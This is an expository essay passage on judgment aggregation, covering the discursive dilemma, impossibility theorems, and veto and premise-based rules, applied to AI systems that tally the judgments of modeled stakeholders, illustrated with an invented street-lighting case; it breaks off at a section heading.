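# Combining the judgments of many modeled stakeholders in one AI decision

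## Asking many modeled people for reasons and a verdict

Judgment aggregation means combining several people's yes-or-no judgments on logically connected propositions into one collective set. Courts with several judges do this, as do promotion committees, expert panels and cabinets. The subject grew out of American legal scholarship of the 1980s, and philosophers and economists gave it a mathematical form after 2000. It starts from the fact that majority voting can produce a contradictory set of collective judgments even when each person's own judgments are consistent.

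The same fact matters for AI systems that consult models of many people before they act. These systems are part of pluralistic alignment, the design of AI systems to serve people whose values and views differ. A modeled stakeholder is the system's representation of a person affected by its decision, and the system can ask it what that person would judge. A system that asks for reasons as well as a verdict gets several tallies instead of one, and these may be inconsistent with one another.

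### Where the modeled people come from

The simplest way to model somebody is to give a language model the person's age, sex and politics and ask it to play that person. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) cites several studies in which this produced biased and inaccurate portrayals. Developers have since turned to more detailed information about each person. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where an agent interviews its user, keeps a written memory of the user's views, and later writes opinions and ranks proposed statements while the user is away. By May 2026 the platform had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. Instead of using interviews, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) fits a short list of weights to each person's choices between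 pairs of outputs. The result is a personal reward model, which scores any new output by how much that person would favor it. An older system, *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), models every individual who labeled a dataset, places chosen labelers on simulated juries and predicts each juror's decision.

Jarrett, Tessler and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, went furthest in defining what such a model has to get right. They used records of an experiment in which groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom looked for common ground on a political question. Each participant wrote an opinion. A language model serving as mediator drafted a consensus statement from the opinions, each participant critiqued the draft, and the mediator revised it. The records cover 1,662 episodes and 2,290 participants. The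 researchers fine-tuned two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, on part of these records. The models were trained to write the critique that a particular participant would have written, given the question, that participant's opinion and the draft.

Jarrett and colleagues argue that imitation alone is a poor measure of success. It is too strict because a model can miss a person's style without changing anything that matters to the mediator, and too lax because small departures can compound as a discussion goes on. They instead compare the participants' expected payoffs when the process runs with the real people and when models replace some or all of them. The largest gap, over a chosen class of decision mechanisms and payoff functions, measures how badly the models represent the people.

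On this test, critiques from the fine-tuned models led to revised statements with little or no loss of estimated agreement, while critiques from the untuned models caused a large loss. In a second comparison, another language model judged how well the revised statements matched those produced from real critiques. Replacing one participant's critique with one from the weakest model left a gap of 13% to the best attainable score, and replacing everyone's left a gap of 30%. The mediator seems to disregard outlying critiques, which limits the harm from one bad stand-in. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is limited, because the agreement scores came from a model of the participants and real people still wrote the opening opinions.

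*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to tally agents' judgments rather than let the agents talk until they agree. In the study, 746 people took part in budget decisions on AI safety, sometimes in person and sometimes through an agent that had interviewed them. On a ten-point scale, they rated speaking for themselves at 7.6, the agents at 6.9, and a single AI that only took their input at 6.1. But in nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, an agent pulled the result further toward its own person's position when its instructions made it wordier or less cooperative, or when it spoke later. Counting yes-or-no answers removes these advantages, because each modeled person counts once on each proposition, however long the message. It also leaves a record of reasons that people can inspect.

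### Judgments, preferences, votes and forecasts

In this literature, "judgment" has a narrow sense that goes back to Kornhauser and Sager's *Unpacking the Court* (1986). They call a preference "limited and sovereign", meaning that it concerns only the person's own values and advantage, and that the person has the last word on it. If one diner prefers meat and another prefers fish, neither is mistaken. But if one judges that meat is the healthier food and the other judges that fish is, at least one of them is wrong, and each has a reason to reconsider on hearing the other. List and Pettit (2002) stress in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that judgments in this sense are also all-or-nothing. Being 70% confident that a street is safe is a credence, or degree of belief, and combining credences is a separate problem.

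How much people's reasons should count depends on whether they have expressed preferences or judgments. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, imagine three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia wants the bistro and Lisa wants the rib restaurant, each because she thinks the food there is better. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but wants the bistro, because it is nearby and she cares only about convenience. The bistro wins a vote on the restaurant, but the rib restaurant wins if they vote on the reasons, because two of the three choose by food quality and two think the ribs are better. The friends should go to the bistro, since it would be bizarre to deny Jane her vote because she cast it for convenience. The mismatch becomes a difficulty when the members offer their reasons as claims that others can dispute and the group has to justify its decision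 by citing them.

Many questions that an AI system would ask mix judgment with preference. Whether a saving is "worthwhile", for example, depends partly on what a person values. Kornhauser and Sager reasonably answer that even if all such claims are preferences underneath, as a skeptic may say, "given this value, that conclusion follows" is still a judgment, and anyone who shares the value can check it. The rankings in Freedman's juries and on the Habermolt platform leave out this link between value and conclusion. They count which output or statement a modeled person would put first, but not the person's reasons.

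A modeled judgment is not a vote either, because voting is something a person does, with a right and a responsibility that no prediction carries. *From Role to Person*, a 2026 paper on AI stand-ins for absent colleagues, holds that a "twin agent" may represent a person but should never commit actions on that person's behalf. Jarrett and colleagues likewise say they trained their models for simulation and do not advocate using them to replace human accountability. But on Habermolt, an agent's ranking enters the count while its user is absent, although the user can later edit or withdraw it. When an AI system reports that 68 modeled residents "voted" for something, the report should be read as a prediction that 68 people would say yes.

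That makes a modeled judgment a kind of forecast of what a person would conclude, not of what they would do. A resident may think the streets are unsafe but never complain, sign a petition or change her route home. A model could predict her behavior correctly and still be wrong about what she thinks. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents for professional work, similarly distinguishes competence from personal fidelity, since two analysts can read the same records and reach different conclusions because they start from different assumptions or accept different tradeoffs. The survey proposes testing a personal model on held-out cases in which the person makes or assesses a decision from comparable information.

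### The street-lights case

The following case is invented. An AI system runs a town's street lighting and is considering whether to switch the lights off after midnight. It consults 100 modeled residents and puts three propositions to each:

- p: Switching off after midnight brings a worthwhile benefit.
- q: The streets would stay safe.
- r: The lights should go off after midnight.

The propositions p and q are premises, which serve as reasons for or against the verdict, r. The verdict says what should be done, and the literature usually calls it the conclusion. All 100 residents accept the same linking rule, which states how the premises settle the verdict. Under this rule, which lawyers would call doctrine, r holds if and only if p and q both hold. The residents disagree only about the premises, and they answer as follows.

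| Modeled residents | p: worthwhile benefit | q: streets stay safe | r: lights off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | yes | yes | yes |
| 33 | yes | no | no |
| 32 | no | yes | no |
| **Yes answers** | **68** | **67** | **35** |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

Each group's row follows the linking rule. The 35 people who see a benefit and expect safe streets want the lights off, while the 33 who doubt the safety and the 32 who doubt the benefit want them on. The bottom row, which shows the majority view on each question, breaks the rule. Majorities hold that there is a worthwhile benefit and that the streets would stay safe, but a majority of 65 rejects turning the lights off, which everyone agrees follows from those two views.

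*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) sets out the standard definitions, which let us state exactly what has gone wrong. The agenda is the list of propositions to be judged, together with their negations, so here it has six members: p, not-p, q, not-q, r and not-r. A judgment set is the collection of propositions on the agenda that one person, or the group, accepts. It is complete if it contains one member of every pair, and consistent if all its members can be true together, given the linking rule. Of the eight complete judgment sets on this agenda, four are consistent: {p, q, r}, {p, not-q, not-r}, {not-p, q, not-r} and {not-p, not-q, not-r}. The residents hold the first three, and nobody holds the fourth. A profile lists every individual's judgment set, so here it has 100 entries. An aggregation rule turns every admissible profile into a collective judgment set. Majority voting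 on each proposition is one such rule, and from this profile it yields {p, q, not-r}, which is complete but inconsistent.

This happens because only 35 people accept both p and q, and only those 35 accept r. That is the smallest possible overlap when 68 of 100 people accept p and 67 accept q (68 + 67 − 100). The premise tallies alone would guarantee a majority for r only if they added up to more than 150.

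More premises make the gap wider. List and Pettit describe three workers in an employee-owned company who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises, so every premise has two votes out of three but no worker supports the proposal.

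Either decision by the lighting system is awkward to justify. If it leaves the lights on and a resident asks why, it can answer that 65 of the 100 modeled residents were against switching off. But if the resident asks what most people had against it, the system has no answer, because no single objection has majority support. If it turns the lights off instead, it can cite two reasons that most residents share, the benefit and the safety of the streets, even though most of them oppose the decision.

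### From a contract case to a general problem

The law professors Kornhauser and Sager came to the subject by noticing that theories of judging treated it as a solitary act, although higher courts decide in panels. In 1986 they asked whether a panel inherits the good qualities of its members. If each judge is consistent, giving the same ruling whenever the same case recurs, the court is consistent too. But even if each judge is coherent, deciding cases from a unified set of principles, the court's decisions may not follow from any such set. Their article already includes a case with several issues, a criminal appeal in which the defendant offers two separate grounds for reversal.

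The standard example is a breach-of-contract suit, which List and Pettit take from Kornhauser and Sager's *The One and the Many* (1993). Legal doctrine makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it. One of three judges finds both a contract and a breach. Another finds a contract but no breach. The third finds no valid contract, but finds that the conduct would have breached one. If the court votes issue by issue, both findings pass by two to one and the defendant is liable. If each judge votes on the case as a whole, the defendant is found not liable by the same margin. Kornhauser named this the doctrinal paradox in 1992. List notes that the observation is older than the name. Vacca published a similar example in 1921, and the French mathematician Guilbaud wrote about a "logical problem of aggregation" decades before Kornhauser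 and Sager.

Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, argued that the problem can arise wherever a group tries to make judgments on the basis of reasons, with or without a body of legal doctrine, and he therefore called it "discursive". He preferred "dilemma" to "paradox" because nothing about it is strictly paradoxical. The group must either respond to its members' views on every proposition and risk contradicting itself, or keep its collective view rational and overrule a majority on some proposition. Pettit also described a mirror image, in which any one reason is enough for the conclusion. The street-lights case is an example if the verdict is "the lights should stay on". Either doubt is enough for that verdict. The doubt about the benefit has 32 supporters and the doubt about safety has 33, so the two minorities together make a majority of 65.

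List and Pettit then supplied the first formal model, in which the court is one example among many. They also pointed out that a group can restore consistency by overruling the majority on a premise instead of on the verdict. The town, for example, could accept the 65 votes against switching off and declare, against the view of 67 residents, that the streets would not stay safe.

*The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation theory* (2012) distinguishes the doctrinal paradox from the discursive dilemma, though writers often use the terms interchangeably. The doctrinal paradox is a disagreement between two procedures. A premise-based procedure takes majority votes on the premises and derives the verdict from them, which turns the town's lights off. A conclusion-based procedure takes a majority vote on the verdict alone, which leaves them on. Each result is consistent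 by itself, and the problem is which procedure to use. In the discursive dilemma, the group votes on the premises and the verdict, and gets a single set of judgments, {p, q, not-r}, that is inconsistent.

The dilemma can arise even when the propositions are not divided into premises and a verdict. List gives the example of a government that must judge whether it can afford a budget deficit, whether it should raise health spending if it can afford one, and whether it should raise health spending. A third of the members accept all three propositions. Another third accept only that the deficit is affordable, and the last third accept only that health spending should rise if the deficit is affordable. Majorities then contradict themselves by accepting the first two propositions and rejecting the third.

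This distinction affects how to test modeled people. Jarrett and colleagues call a model a good representative when it can stand in for a person without changing the outcome, and the outcome depends on the procedure. Suppose the model of one of the 33 residents who accept only p wrongly reports that she accepts only q. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the model still represents her perfectly, since she rejects r either way. Under the premise-based procedure, the error takes a vote from p and adds one to q. This doesn't change the outcome when p has 68 votes and q has 67, but if p had only 51, it would have lost its majority and the lights would have stayed on. Checking modeled residents only on their verdicts therefore gives a system little basis for counting their reasons.

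### When majorities can conflict

Whether majority voting is safe depends on the agenda. A set of propositions is minimally inconsistent if it is inconsistent but becomes consistent when any one member is removed. Given the linking rule, {p, q, not-r} is such a set, because any two of its members are consistent. Each pair matches the position of one group of residents: 35 accept p and q, 33 accept p and not-r (they expect a benefit but want the lights on), and the other 32 accept q and not-r. The set {p, q, r, not-r} is inconsistent but not minimally so, because r and not-r contradict each other even without p and q.

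Majorities can be inconsistent whenever the agenda has a minimally inconsistent subset of three or more propositions. List credits this result to work that Dietrich and List, and separately Nehring and Puppe, published in 2007. The threshold is three because any two majorities must overlap. If two contradictory propositions each had a majority among 100 people, the two groups of at least 51 would share at least two members, who would accept a contradiction. This cannot happen, since everyone is consistent. Three majorities don't need to have a member in common. They require at least 153 acceptances in total, and 100 consistent people can supply up to 200, because each may accept any two of the three propositions. In the street-lights case, p has 68 acceptances, q has 67 and not-r has 65. The total is exactly 200, so every resident accepts two of the propositions and rejects the third.

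The same idea produces a conflict on any agenda of this kind. We can pick three propositions from a minimally inconsistent set with three or more members, and divide the people into three groups, each smaller than half. Each group rejects a different one of the three propositions and accepts everything else in the set. Each group's position is consistent, because removing any member from a minimally inconsistent set leaves a consistent one. But only one group rejects each of the three propositions, and everyone accepts the rest, so each proposition in the inconsistent set has majority support.

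Majority voting always gives consistent answers on an agenda without such a subset. The lighting system could safely ask about the benefit and the safety of the streets if it never asked for the verdict, and it could ask any number of unrelated questions. Its answers can become inconsistent when it asks for both reasons and a verdict, but asking for both is what makes the consultation informative. This can happen even if the system asks the questions at different times. List and Pettit describe a political party that announces tax cuts in January and more defense spending in June, each by majority vote, and in September has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. A system that consults its modeled residents every month and keeps the results on record can build up a minimally inconsistent set in the same way, even if no one ever considers the three questions together.

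The problem remains if we ask for rankings instead of reasons. In Condorcet's eighteenth-century paradox of voting, majorities rank a first option as better than a second, the second as better than a third, and the third as better than the first. Any two of these comparisons can be true together, but all three cannot, so Condorcet's cycle is another case of List's general condition. List and Pettit proved that the same conflict arises for a class of rules that settle each proposition separately, not just for majority voting.

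## The impossibility theorems

The impossibility theorems rule out most of the obvious repairs to majority voting when it contradicts itself, such as requiring 60 of the town's votes instead of 51, giving some residents more weight, or setting a different threshold for each proposition. Each theorem shows that, for a certain class of agendas, either no aggregation rule meets a few given conditions or only unacceptable rules do. How much this should worry the designer of an AI system depends on whether the designer has reason to want those conditions. The conditions were devised with courts and committees in mind, and some of the reasons for wanting them change when the judgments come from models of people.

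### What to ask of an aggregation rule

Universal domain requires the rule to work for every profile of consistent and complete judgment sets. Each of the 100 residents can hold any of four such sets, which makes 4¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁶⁰, possible profiles. List and Pettit call this condition "scarcely contestable", and a designer has an extra reason to want it, because the system runs unattended and the modeled residents' answers aren't known in advance. Language models often give inconsistent answers, but the theorems still apply, because a rule that must also handle inconsistent judgment sets still has to work for all the consistent ones.

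Collective rationality requires the collective judgment set to be consistent and complete. The system needs consistency to justify its decisions, but completeness is easier to give up, as List also thinks. The lights are either on or off after midnight, so the system has to decide r, but it could leave open whether the streets would stay safe.

Independence requires the collective judgment on a proposition to depend only on the individual judgments on that proposition. This makes the system easy to audit, because the tally on q is enough to explain its judgment that the streets would stay safe. Independence also protects against strategic answers. List reports that a rule is immune to them exactly when it satisfies both independence and monotonicity, which is defined below. Modeled residents may not answer strategically themselves, but on a platform like Habermolt, where users can edit what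 their agents submit, a user who knew the rule could change an answer about safety in order to change the verdict. The argument against independence is that what people think about p and q is relevant to r, but a rule that satisfies independence has to ignore it when settling r. List considers giving up independence the most promising way around the theorems.

Systematicity combines independence with neutrality, the requirement that the same criterion of acceptance apply to every proposition, including a proposition and its negation. List and Pettit concede that systematicity is more controversial than their other conditions, and a designer often has good reason to reject it. Wrongly declaring dark streets safe is worse than wrongly declaring them unsafe, so a careful town might require 80 votes to accept q but only 21 to accept not-q.

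Anonymity requires that the result stay the same if people swap judgment sets. This suits a town whose residents have equal standing, but a designer might want to give more weight to people on the darkest streets, or less weight to models that have predicted their people badly. Most of the later theorems therefore require only that the rule not be a dictatorship, which is a much weaker condition. A dictatorship is a rule under which the collective judgment set is always that of one particular person, chosen in advance. For example, if the system always copied modeled resident 17, whatever the other 99 answered, resident 17 would be a dictator.

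Monotonicity means that if the group accepts p, it must still accept p when one more person comes to accept it and everyone else's judgments stay the same. A designer probably has little reason to give this up. Nehring and Puppe (2007) write in *Consistent Judgement Aggregation* that they know of no interesting rule that satisfies independence but not monotonicity.

Unanimity preservation requires the group to adopt any judgment set that everyone holds. Together with independence, it means that the group must accept any individual proposition that everyone accepts. A designer might hesitate to require this, because 100 modeled residents that run on the same language model may agree only because they share its bias. But a system that overrides their agreement must take its judgment from another source instead of aggregating theirs.

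Apart from ties, majority voting meets all these conditions except consistency.

### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule satisfies universal domain, collective rationality, systematicity and anonymity if the agenda contains two independent propositions and their conjunction. The result also holds with "or" or "if-then" in place of "and". The theorem applies to the street-lights agenda because the linking rule makes r equivalent to "p and q".

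In the proof, anonymity and systematicity imply that only the number of supporters matters, so two propositions with equally many supporters must both pass or both fail. If 50 of the 100 residents accept r and 50 reject it, the group has to accept both r and not-r or accept neither, and either outcome violates collective rationality.

List and Pettit show that the problem also arises with an odd number of people, so it isn't just a matter of ties. Suppose the town adds one resident. Of the 101, 50 accept p, q and r, one accepts only p, one accepts only q, and 49 accept none of the three. Then p, q and not-r have 51 supporters each. If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it is committed to not-p, not-q and r, also a contradiction. Raising the threshold to 60 votes doesn't help, because neither p nor not-p passes and the group has no answer.

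Dropping anonymity doesn't help much either. As List reports, Pauly and van Hees showed in 2006 that only dictatorships satisfy the remaining conditions on the same agendas.

### Which agendas leave only dictatorships

Later theorems use three properties of agendas to identify exactly which agendas lead to impossibility. Conversely, if an agenda lacks the property a theorem requires, some less degenerate rule meets that theorem's conditions.

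An agenda is non-simple if it has a minimally inconsistent subset of three or more propositions, as the street-lights agenda does in {p, q, not-r}. Suppose instead that a town asks only whether the lights should be off from midnight to dawn and whether they should be off from one o'clock to dawn. This agenda is simple even though a yes to the first question implies a yes to the second, because every minimally inconsistent subset has just two propositions.

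An agenda is even-number-negatable if it has a minimally inconsistent subset that becomes consistent when we negate an even number of its members. The street-lights agenda has this property too, because negating p and q turns {p, q, not-r} into {not-p, not-q, not-r}, which is consistent. Agendas lack it only when their logical connections amount to "not" and "if and only if". Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, give the example of two propositions and a third that says they are equivalent. A town might ask whether the north side should go dark, whether the south side should, and whether both should get the same treatment. A consistent person accepts either exactly one of these or all three. One rule that always gives consistent results here is to pick three residents and accept a proposition if an odd number of them accept it. This rule violates monotonicity,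 because a proposition passes with one supporter but fails with two.

The third property, total blockedness, holds when a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition on the agenda to every other. One proposition conditionally entails another if the first, together with other propositions on the agenda, entails the second. These other propositions must be consistent with the first proposition and, separately, with the negation of the second. For example, p conditionally entails r, because anyone who accepts both p and q must accept r.

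The following table lists the resulting theorems. All of them assume universal domain and collective rationality.

| Agenda | Further conditions on the rule | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Non-simple and even-number-negatable | Systematicity | Dictatorships and inverse dictatorships |
| Non-simple | Systematicity, monotonicity | Dictatorships |
| Totally blocked and even-number-negatable | Independence, unanimity preservation | Dictatorships |
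| Totally blocked | Independence, unanimity preservation, monotonicity | Dictatorships |

Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, proved the result that uses systematicity alone. Dokow and Holzman proved the one that uses independence and unanimity preservation, and Dietrich and List also proved its impossibility half. Nehring and Puppe first obtained the two results with monotonicity in 2002, while studying voting rules that resist strategic voting. Filmus, in *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity*, has since extended Dokow and Holzman's result to rules that need not preserve unanimity, and formalized the main results in the proof-checking language Lean.

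An inverse dictatorship always adopts the opposite of everything one person accepts. It cannot work in the street lights example, because the opposite of {p, not-q, not-r} is {not-p, q, r}, which breaks the linking rule. So the only systematic rules left for this agenda are dictatorships.

### The veto rule

Independence alone leaves more room, because the street-lights agenda is not totally blocked. Dokow and Holzman work through this very agenda. Apart from pairs such as p and not-p, its minimally inconsistent sets are {not-p, r}, {not-q, r} and {p, q, not-r}. These give ten conditional entailments:

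- r leads to p and to q.
- p leads to r (given q) and to not-q (given not-r).
- q leads to r (given p) and to not-p (given not-r).
- not-p leads to not-r, and so does not-q.
- not-r leads to not-p (given q) and to not-q (given p).

No negated proposition entails an unnegated one. A chain of entailments that starts at not-r can therefore reach not-p and not-q, but never p, q or r.

A rule can therefore treat p, q and r differently from their negations. Under the veto rule, the group accepts one of these three propositions if all 100 residents accept it, and otherwise accepts its negation. The result is always complete and consistent, the latter because everyone accepts r exactly when everyone accepts both p and q. The rule satisfies independence, anonymity, monotonicity and unanimity preservation, and fails only the neutrality part of systematicity.

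In the street-lights case, the veto rule yields {not-p, not-q, not-r}. The lights stay on, as 65 residents want, but the group rejects the claim about the benefit, which 68 residents accept, and the claim about the safety of the streets, which 67 accept. This is also the only consistent judgment set that none of the 100 residents holds.

A designer cannot soften the rule by requiring slightly less than unanimity. Suppose p and q each needed at least 99 votes to pass. If one resident rejected p but not q, and another rejected q but not p, both premises would pass, so r would have to pass with its 98 votes. But in a town where 98 residents accepted all three propositions and two accepted none, r would pass while p and q failed. Dokow and Holzman report that every rule satisfying independence and unanimity preservation on this agenda requires unanimity within some group and ignores everyone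 else. If the group has one member, the rule is a dictatorship. Under anonymity, the group must be the whole town.

The designer also cannot reverse the default so that the group accepts each proposition unless everyone rejects it. If half the residents accepted only p and the other half only q, the group would accept both premises but reject r, because nobody accepts r. Nehring and Puppe prove that the linking rule determines whether the default must be acceptance or rejection.

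The veto rule is especially error-prone when models stand in for people. Suppose all 100 real residents accepted p, and each model had an independent 1% chance of getting its resident wrong. The modeled group would then reject p about 63% of the time. *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2009) identifies which agendas allow a rule that settles each proposition separately without giving any individual a veto.

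Even this unattractive rule works only for certain linking rules. Nehring and Puppe give a simple test for agendas with logically independent premises and one verdict that depends on all of them. A non-dictatorial rule with independence and monotonicity exists only if exactly one combination of answers to the premises makes the verdict true, or exactly one makes it false. "p and q" passes, since one combination in four makes it true. But suppose the residents agree that the lights should go off if there is a worthwhile benefit and either the streets would stay safe or a night patrol covers them. Three of the eight combinations make this verdict true and five make it false, so only dictatorships satisfy both independence and monotonicity.

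A linking rule that adds up scores also fails. Nehring and Puppe imagine an academic department that hires any candidate whose research and teaching scores total at least ten. If some members give a candidate 4 for research and 6 for teaching, and the rest give 6 and 4, everyone favors hiring. Under a veto rule, the candidate gets only the points that every member grants, which are 4 for each, so the total of 8 falls short.

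Dokow and Holzman show that adding one more question, "p or q", to the agenda also leaves only dictatorships. The town might keep its linking rule but also ask whether to hold a one-week trial, agreeing that a trial is right if at least one premise is true. All 100 residents accept at least one premise, so they would all support the trial. Under the veto rule, the group would have to approve it while rejecting both premises that could justify it.

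### When the residents also judge the linking rule

So far, every resident has had to accept the linking rule. Real residents would not all do so, since some would say that noise, or the look of the old town, matters as well. The system could therefore put a further proposition to them:

- s: The lights should go off after midnight if and only if p and q both hold.

Residents may now give any combination of answers on p, q and r. They must accept s if those answers fit the linking rule and reject s otherwise. This gives eight consistent judgment sets instead of four. All 100 residents in the street-lights case accept s, but under universal domain the aggregation rule must also work for towns where some people reject s.

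The larger agenda is totally blocked. The following conditional entailments form a loop through all eight of its propositions.

| Anyone who accepts | must accept | given |
|---|---|---|
| p | r | q and s |
| r | not-q | p and not-s |
| not-q | not-r | s |
| not-r | q | not-s |
| q | not-s | p and not-r |
| not-s | not-p | q and r |
| not-p | s | not-r |
| s | p | r |

The step from not-r to q becomes possible only when people can reject the linking rule. A resident who wants the lights on and rejects the rule must think both premises are true, because if either were false, the rule would give the answer she wants. The agenda is also even-number-negatable, so Dokow and Holzman's theorem applies, and only dictatorships satisfy both independence and unanimity preservation.

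A single dissenter is enough to make the veto rule produce an inconsistent judgment set. Suppose one of the 35 residents who accept p, q and r changes her mind about r. She still sees the benefit and expects safe streets, but she wants the lights on for the sake of the old town, so she rejects s. Each of the four propositions now has at least one opponent, so the group rejects them all. But s must be true if p, q and r are all false, which contradicts the group's rejection of s.

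Nehring and Puppe's test gives the same answer. On the larger agenda, p, q and r are logically independent, so we can treat them as premises and s as the conclusion they determine. Of the eight combinations of their truth values, four make s true and four make it false, so s fails the test. Their theorem assumes monotonicity, but Dokow and Holzman's doesn't need it.

However, both theorems rely on a narrow reading of "if and only if". In standard propositional logic, s is true whenever r and "p and q" are both true or both false. A resident might see no benefit and want the lights on, but think that noise should count as well. She would naturally say that the linking rule is wrong, but on the standard reading that contradicts her other judgments.

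A designer could instead let people reject the linking rule whatever they think about p, q and r. Then nothing follows from not-s, so no chain leads out of it and the agenda is no longer totally blocked. The veto rule works again. If everyone accepts s, the result is consistent for the same reason as before. If anyone rejects s, the group does too and can consistently hold any view on the other propositions. Nehring and Puppe acknowledge that such "subjunctive" readings are less restrictive and cite work by Dietrich in which some supermajority rules become possible. Disputes about the linking rule therefore force a dictatorship only if the system interprets a rejection in the narrow logical sense.

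The "should" in the verdict makes no comparable difference. The framework covers logics of obligation, as List notes, and the theorems depend only on which sets of propositions are consistent. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (Nagai and Ono, 2026) derives dictatorship even when every proposition is about what must be so. However, "must" there expresses necessity rather than obligation, and the result uses a condition stronger than independence.

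### How the proof finds the dictator

List presents a proof, drawn from Dietrich and List, that uses winning coalitions. A set of people is a winning coalition for a proposition if the group accepts the proposition whenever everyone in the set accepts it and everyone else rejects it. Under majority voting, any 51 residents are a winning coalition for every proposition. Under the veto rule, only the whole town is a winning coalition for p, while any single resident is one for not-p.

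Under independence, the winning coalitions for each proposition describe the rule completely. Under unanimity preservation, the whole town is a winning coalition for every proposition. The proof for the agenda that includes s then takes five steps.

1. If one proposition conditionally entails another, every winning coalition for it also wins for the other. Take p and r, and suppose some coalition wins for p. Let its members accept all four propositions, and let everyone else accept only q and s. The group accepts p because the coalition wins, and accepts q and s because everyone does. It must therefore accept r. Only the coalition's members accept r, so they win for r as well.

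2. All propositions have the same winning coalitions. Whoever wins for p wins for r, whoever wins for r wins for not-q, and so on around the loop back to p.

3. Adding people to a winning coalition leaves it winning. Let everyone accept s and not-r. The original members accept p but not q, the added members accept neither, and everyone else accepts q but not p. The group accepts p, s and not-r, so it must accept not-q. The people who accept not-q are exactly the enlarged coalition.

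4. The people who belong to both of two winning coalitions are themselves a winning coalition. The street-lights profile shows why. If the 68 who accept p and the 67 who accept q both win, the group accepts p, q and s, and must accept r. Only 35 people accept r, so those 35 win. For any other two coalitions, let the people in both accept p and q, let those in only the first accept just p, and let everyone else accept just q. The supporters of q then include the whole second coalition, so they win by step 3.

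5. Some single person decides everything. Taking overlaps again and again leaves a smallest winning coalition, whose members belong to every winning coalition. It has at least one member, because the group cannot accept what everyone rejects. Pick one of its members, and suppose that some set of people containing her did not win. Then the rest of the town would win, since the group must accept either a proposition or its negation. But the rest of the town doesn't include her, and every winning coalition does. So every set that contains her wins, even when she is alone in it.

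Dokow and Holzman show that if we split a winning coalition in two, one of the parts must also win. We can therefore keep splitting until we reach one person who wins alone, the dictator. In a town of 100, this takes at most seven halvings.

The proof also shows why the theorems in the table have different agenda conditions. Systematicity gives step 2 directly, so the agenda need not be totally blocked. Monotonicity gives step 3, so the agenda need not be even-number-negatable. Step 2 fails when everyone has to accept the linking rule. The chains then show that p, q and r have the same winning coalitions, and that the three negations have the same winning coalitions as each other, but a coalition that wins for not-p need not win for p, and the veto rule depends on this difference.

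### Arrow's theorem as a special case

The economist Kenneth Arrow published the best-known impossibility theorem in voting theory in 1951. It applies to rules that turn every possible combination of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. Arrow proved that such a rule must be a dictatorship if it respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two options using only the individual rankings of those two.

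List and Pettit compared Arrow's theorem with their own in 2004 and found that neither follows directly from the other. Arrow's conditions are weaker in some respects, since he requires independence and the absence of a dictator where List and Pettit require systematicity and anonymity. But Arrow also requires unanimity, which List and Pettit do not.

The agenda theorems also cover rankings, because a ranking can be treated as a set of judgments. Suppose the town must rank three plans: lights off, lights dimmed and lights on. The propositions are "off is better than dimmed", "dimmed is better than on" and "off is better than on". Of the eight combinations of answers, two are cycles and the other six are the possible rankings. Given "dimmed is better than on", "off is better than dimmed" entails "off is better than on". Such entailments connect all the propositions and their negations, so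 the agenda is totally blocked. It is also even-number-negatable. Dokow and Holzman's theorem therefore implies Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties, which Dietrich and List also derived. Dokow and Holzman later recovered the version with ties by letting people abstain on some propositions.

Asking for rankings is therefore worse in one respect for the lighting system than asking for reasons. With two premises and an agreed linking rule, the system can still use the veto rule. If it asks modeled residents to rank three plans and settles each pair separately, even the veto rule is inconsistent.

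Translating judgments into preferences works less well than the reverse. We could treat each consistent judgment set as an option and assume that people rank their own set first, but their judgments don't determine how they would rank the others. List and Pettit complete the rankings for the three judges in the contract case so that one judgment set beats every other in head-to-head votes. The rankings then produce no Condorcet cycle, but the majority judgments still contradict each other. List and Pettit also construct the opposite case, in which the rankings produce a cycle but the majority judgments are consistent.

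## Voting on the premises and deriving the verdict

The simplest way around the impossibility theorems is the premise-based procedure, which keeps independence for the premises and gives it up for the verdict.

### How the procedure works

List defines the procedure for any agenda. The designer first marks some of the propositions as premises. The group accepts a premise, or its negation, if more than half of the people accept it. The group then accepts every proposition on the agenda that follows from these majority judgments and the linking rule. The procedure doesn't use the votes on r, so the lighting system could skip that question.

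In the street-lights case both premises pass, so the collective judgment set is {p, q, r} and the lights go off, although 65 of the 100 modeled residents say they should not. Each of those 65 rejects only one premise. If they all rejected both, p and q would get only 35 votes each and the lights would stay on, even though the vote on r would still be 35 to 65. Giving up independence means that the collective judgment on r can change in this way even when no resident's judgment on r does.

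The result is always consistent if the premises are logically independent, meaning that every combination of answers to them is possible. If the premises depend on one another, the result can be inconsistent. For example, the premises might be that safety matters more than money, that money matters more than a dark sky, and that a dark sky matters more than safety. Each could win a majority, but together they form a cycle. Grossi and Pigozzi, in *Judgment Aggregation*, note that the result is still consistent with dependent premises as long as every minimally inconsistent set among them has exactly two members.

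Completeness requires the premises to settle everything else on the agenda. Under the town's linking rule, p and q settle r. But if the residents agreed only that the lights must stay on when either premise fails, accepting both premises would leave r open. A 50 to 50 vote on a premise also leaves a gap. *Factoring out the impossibility of logical aggregation* (Mongin, 2008) avoids ties by leaving out one person whenever the number of people is even. A cautious town might prefer to count a tie on safety as a no.

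### Reasons that people can contest

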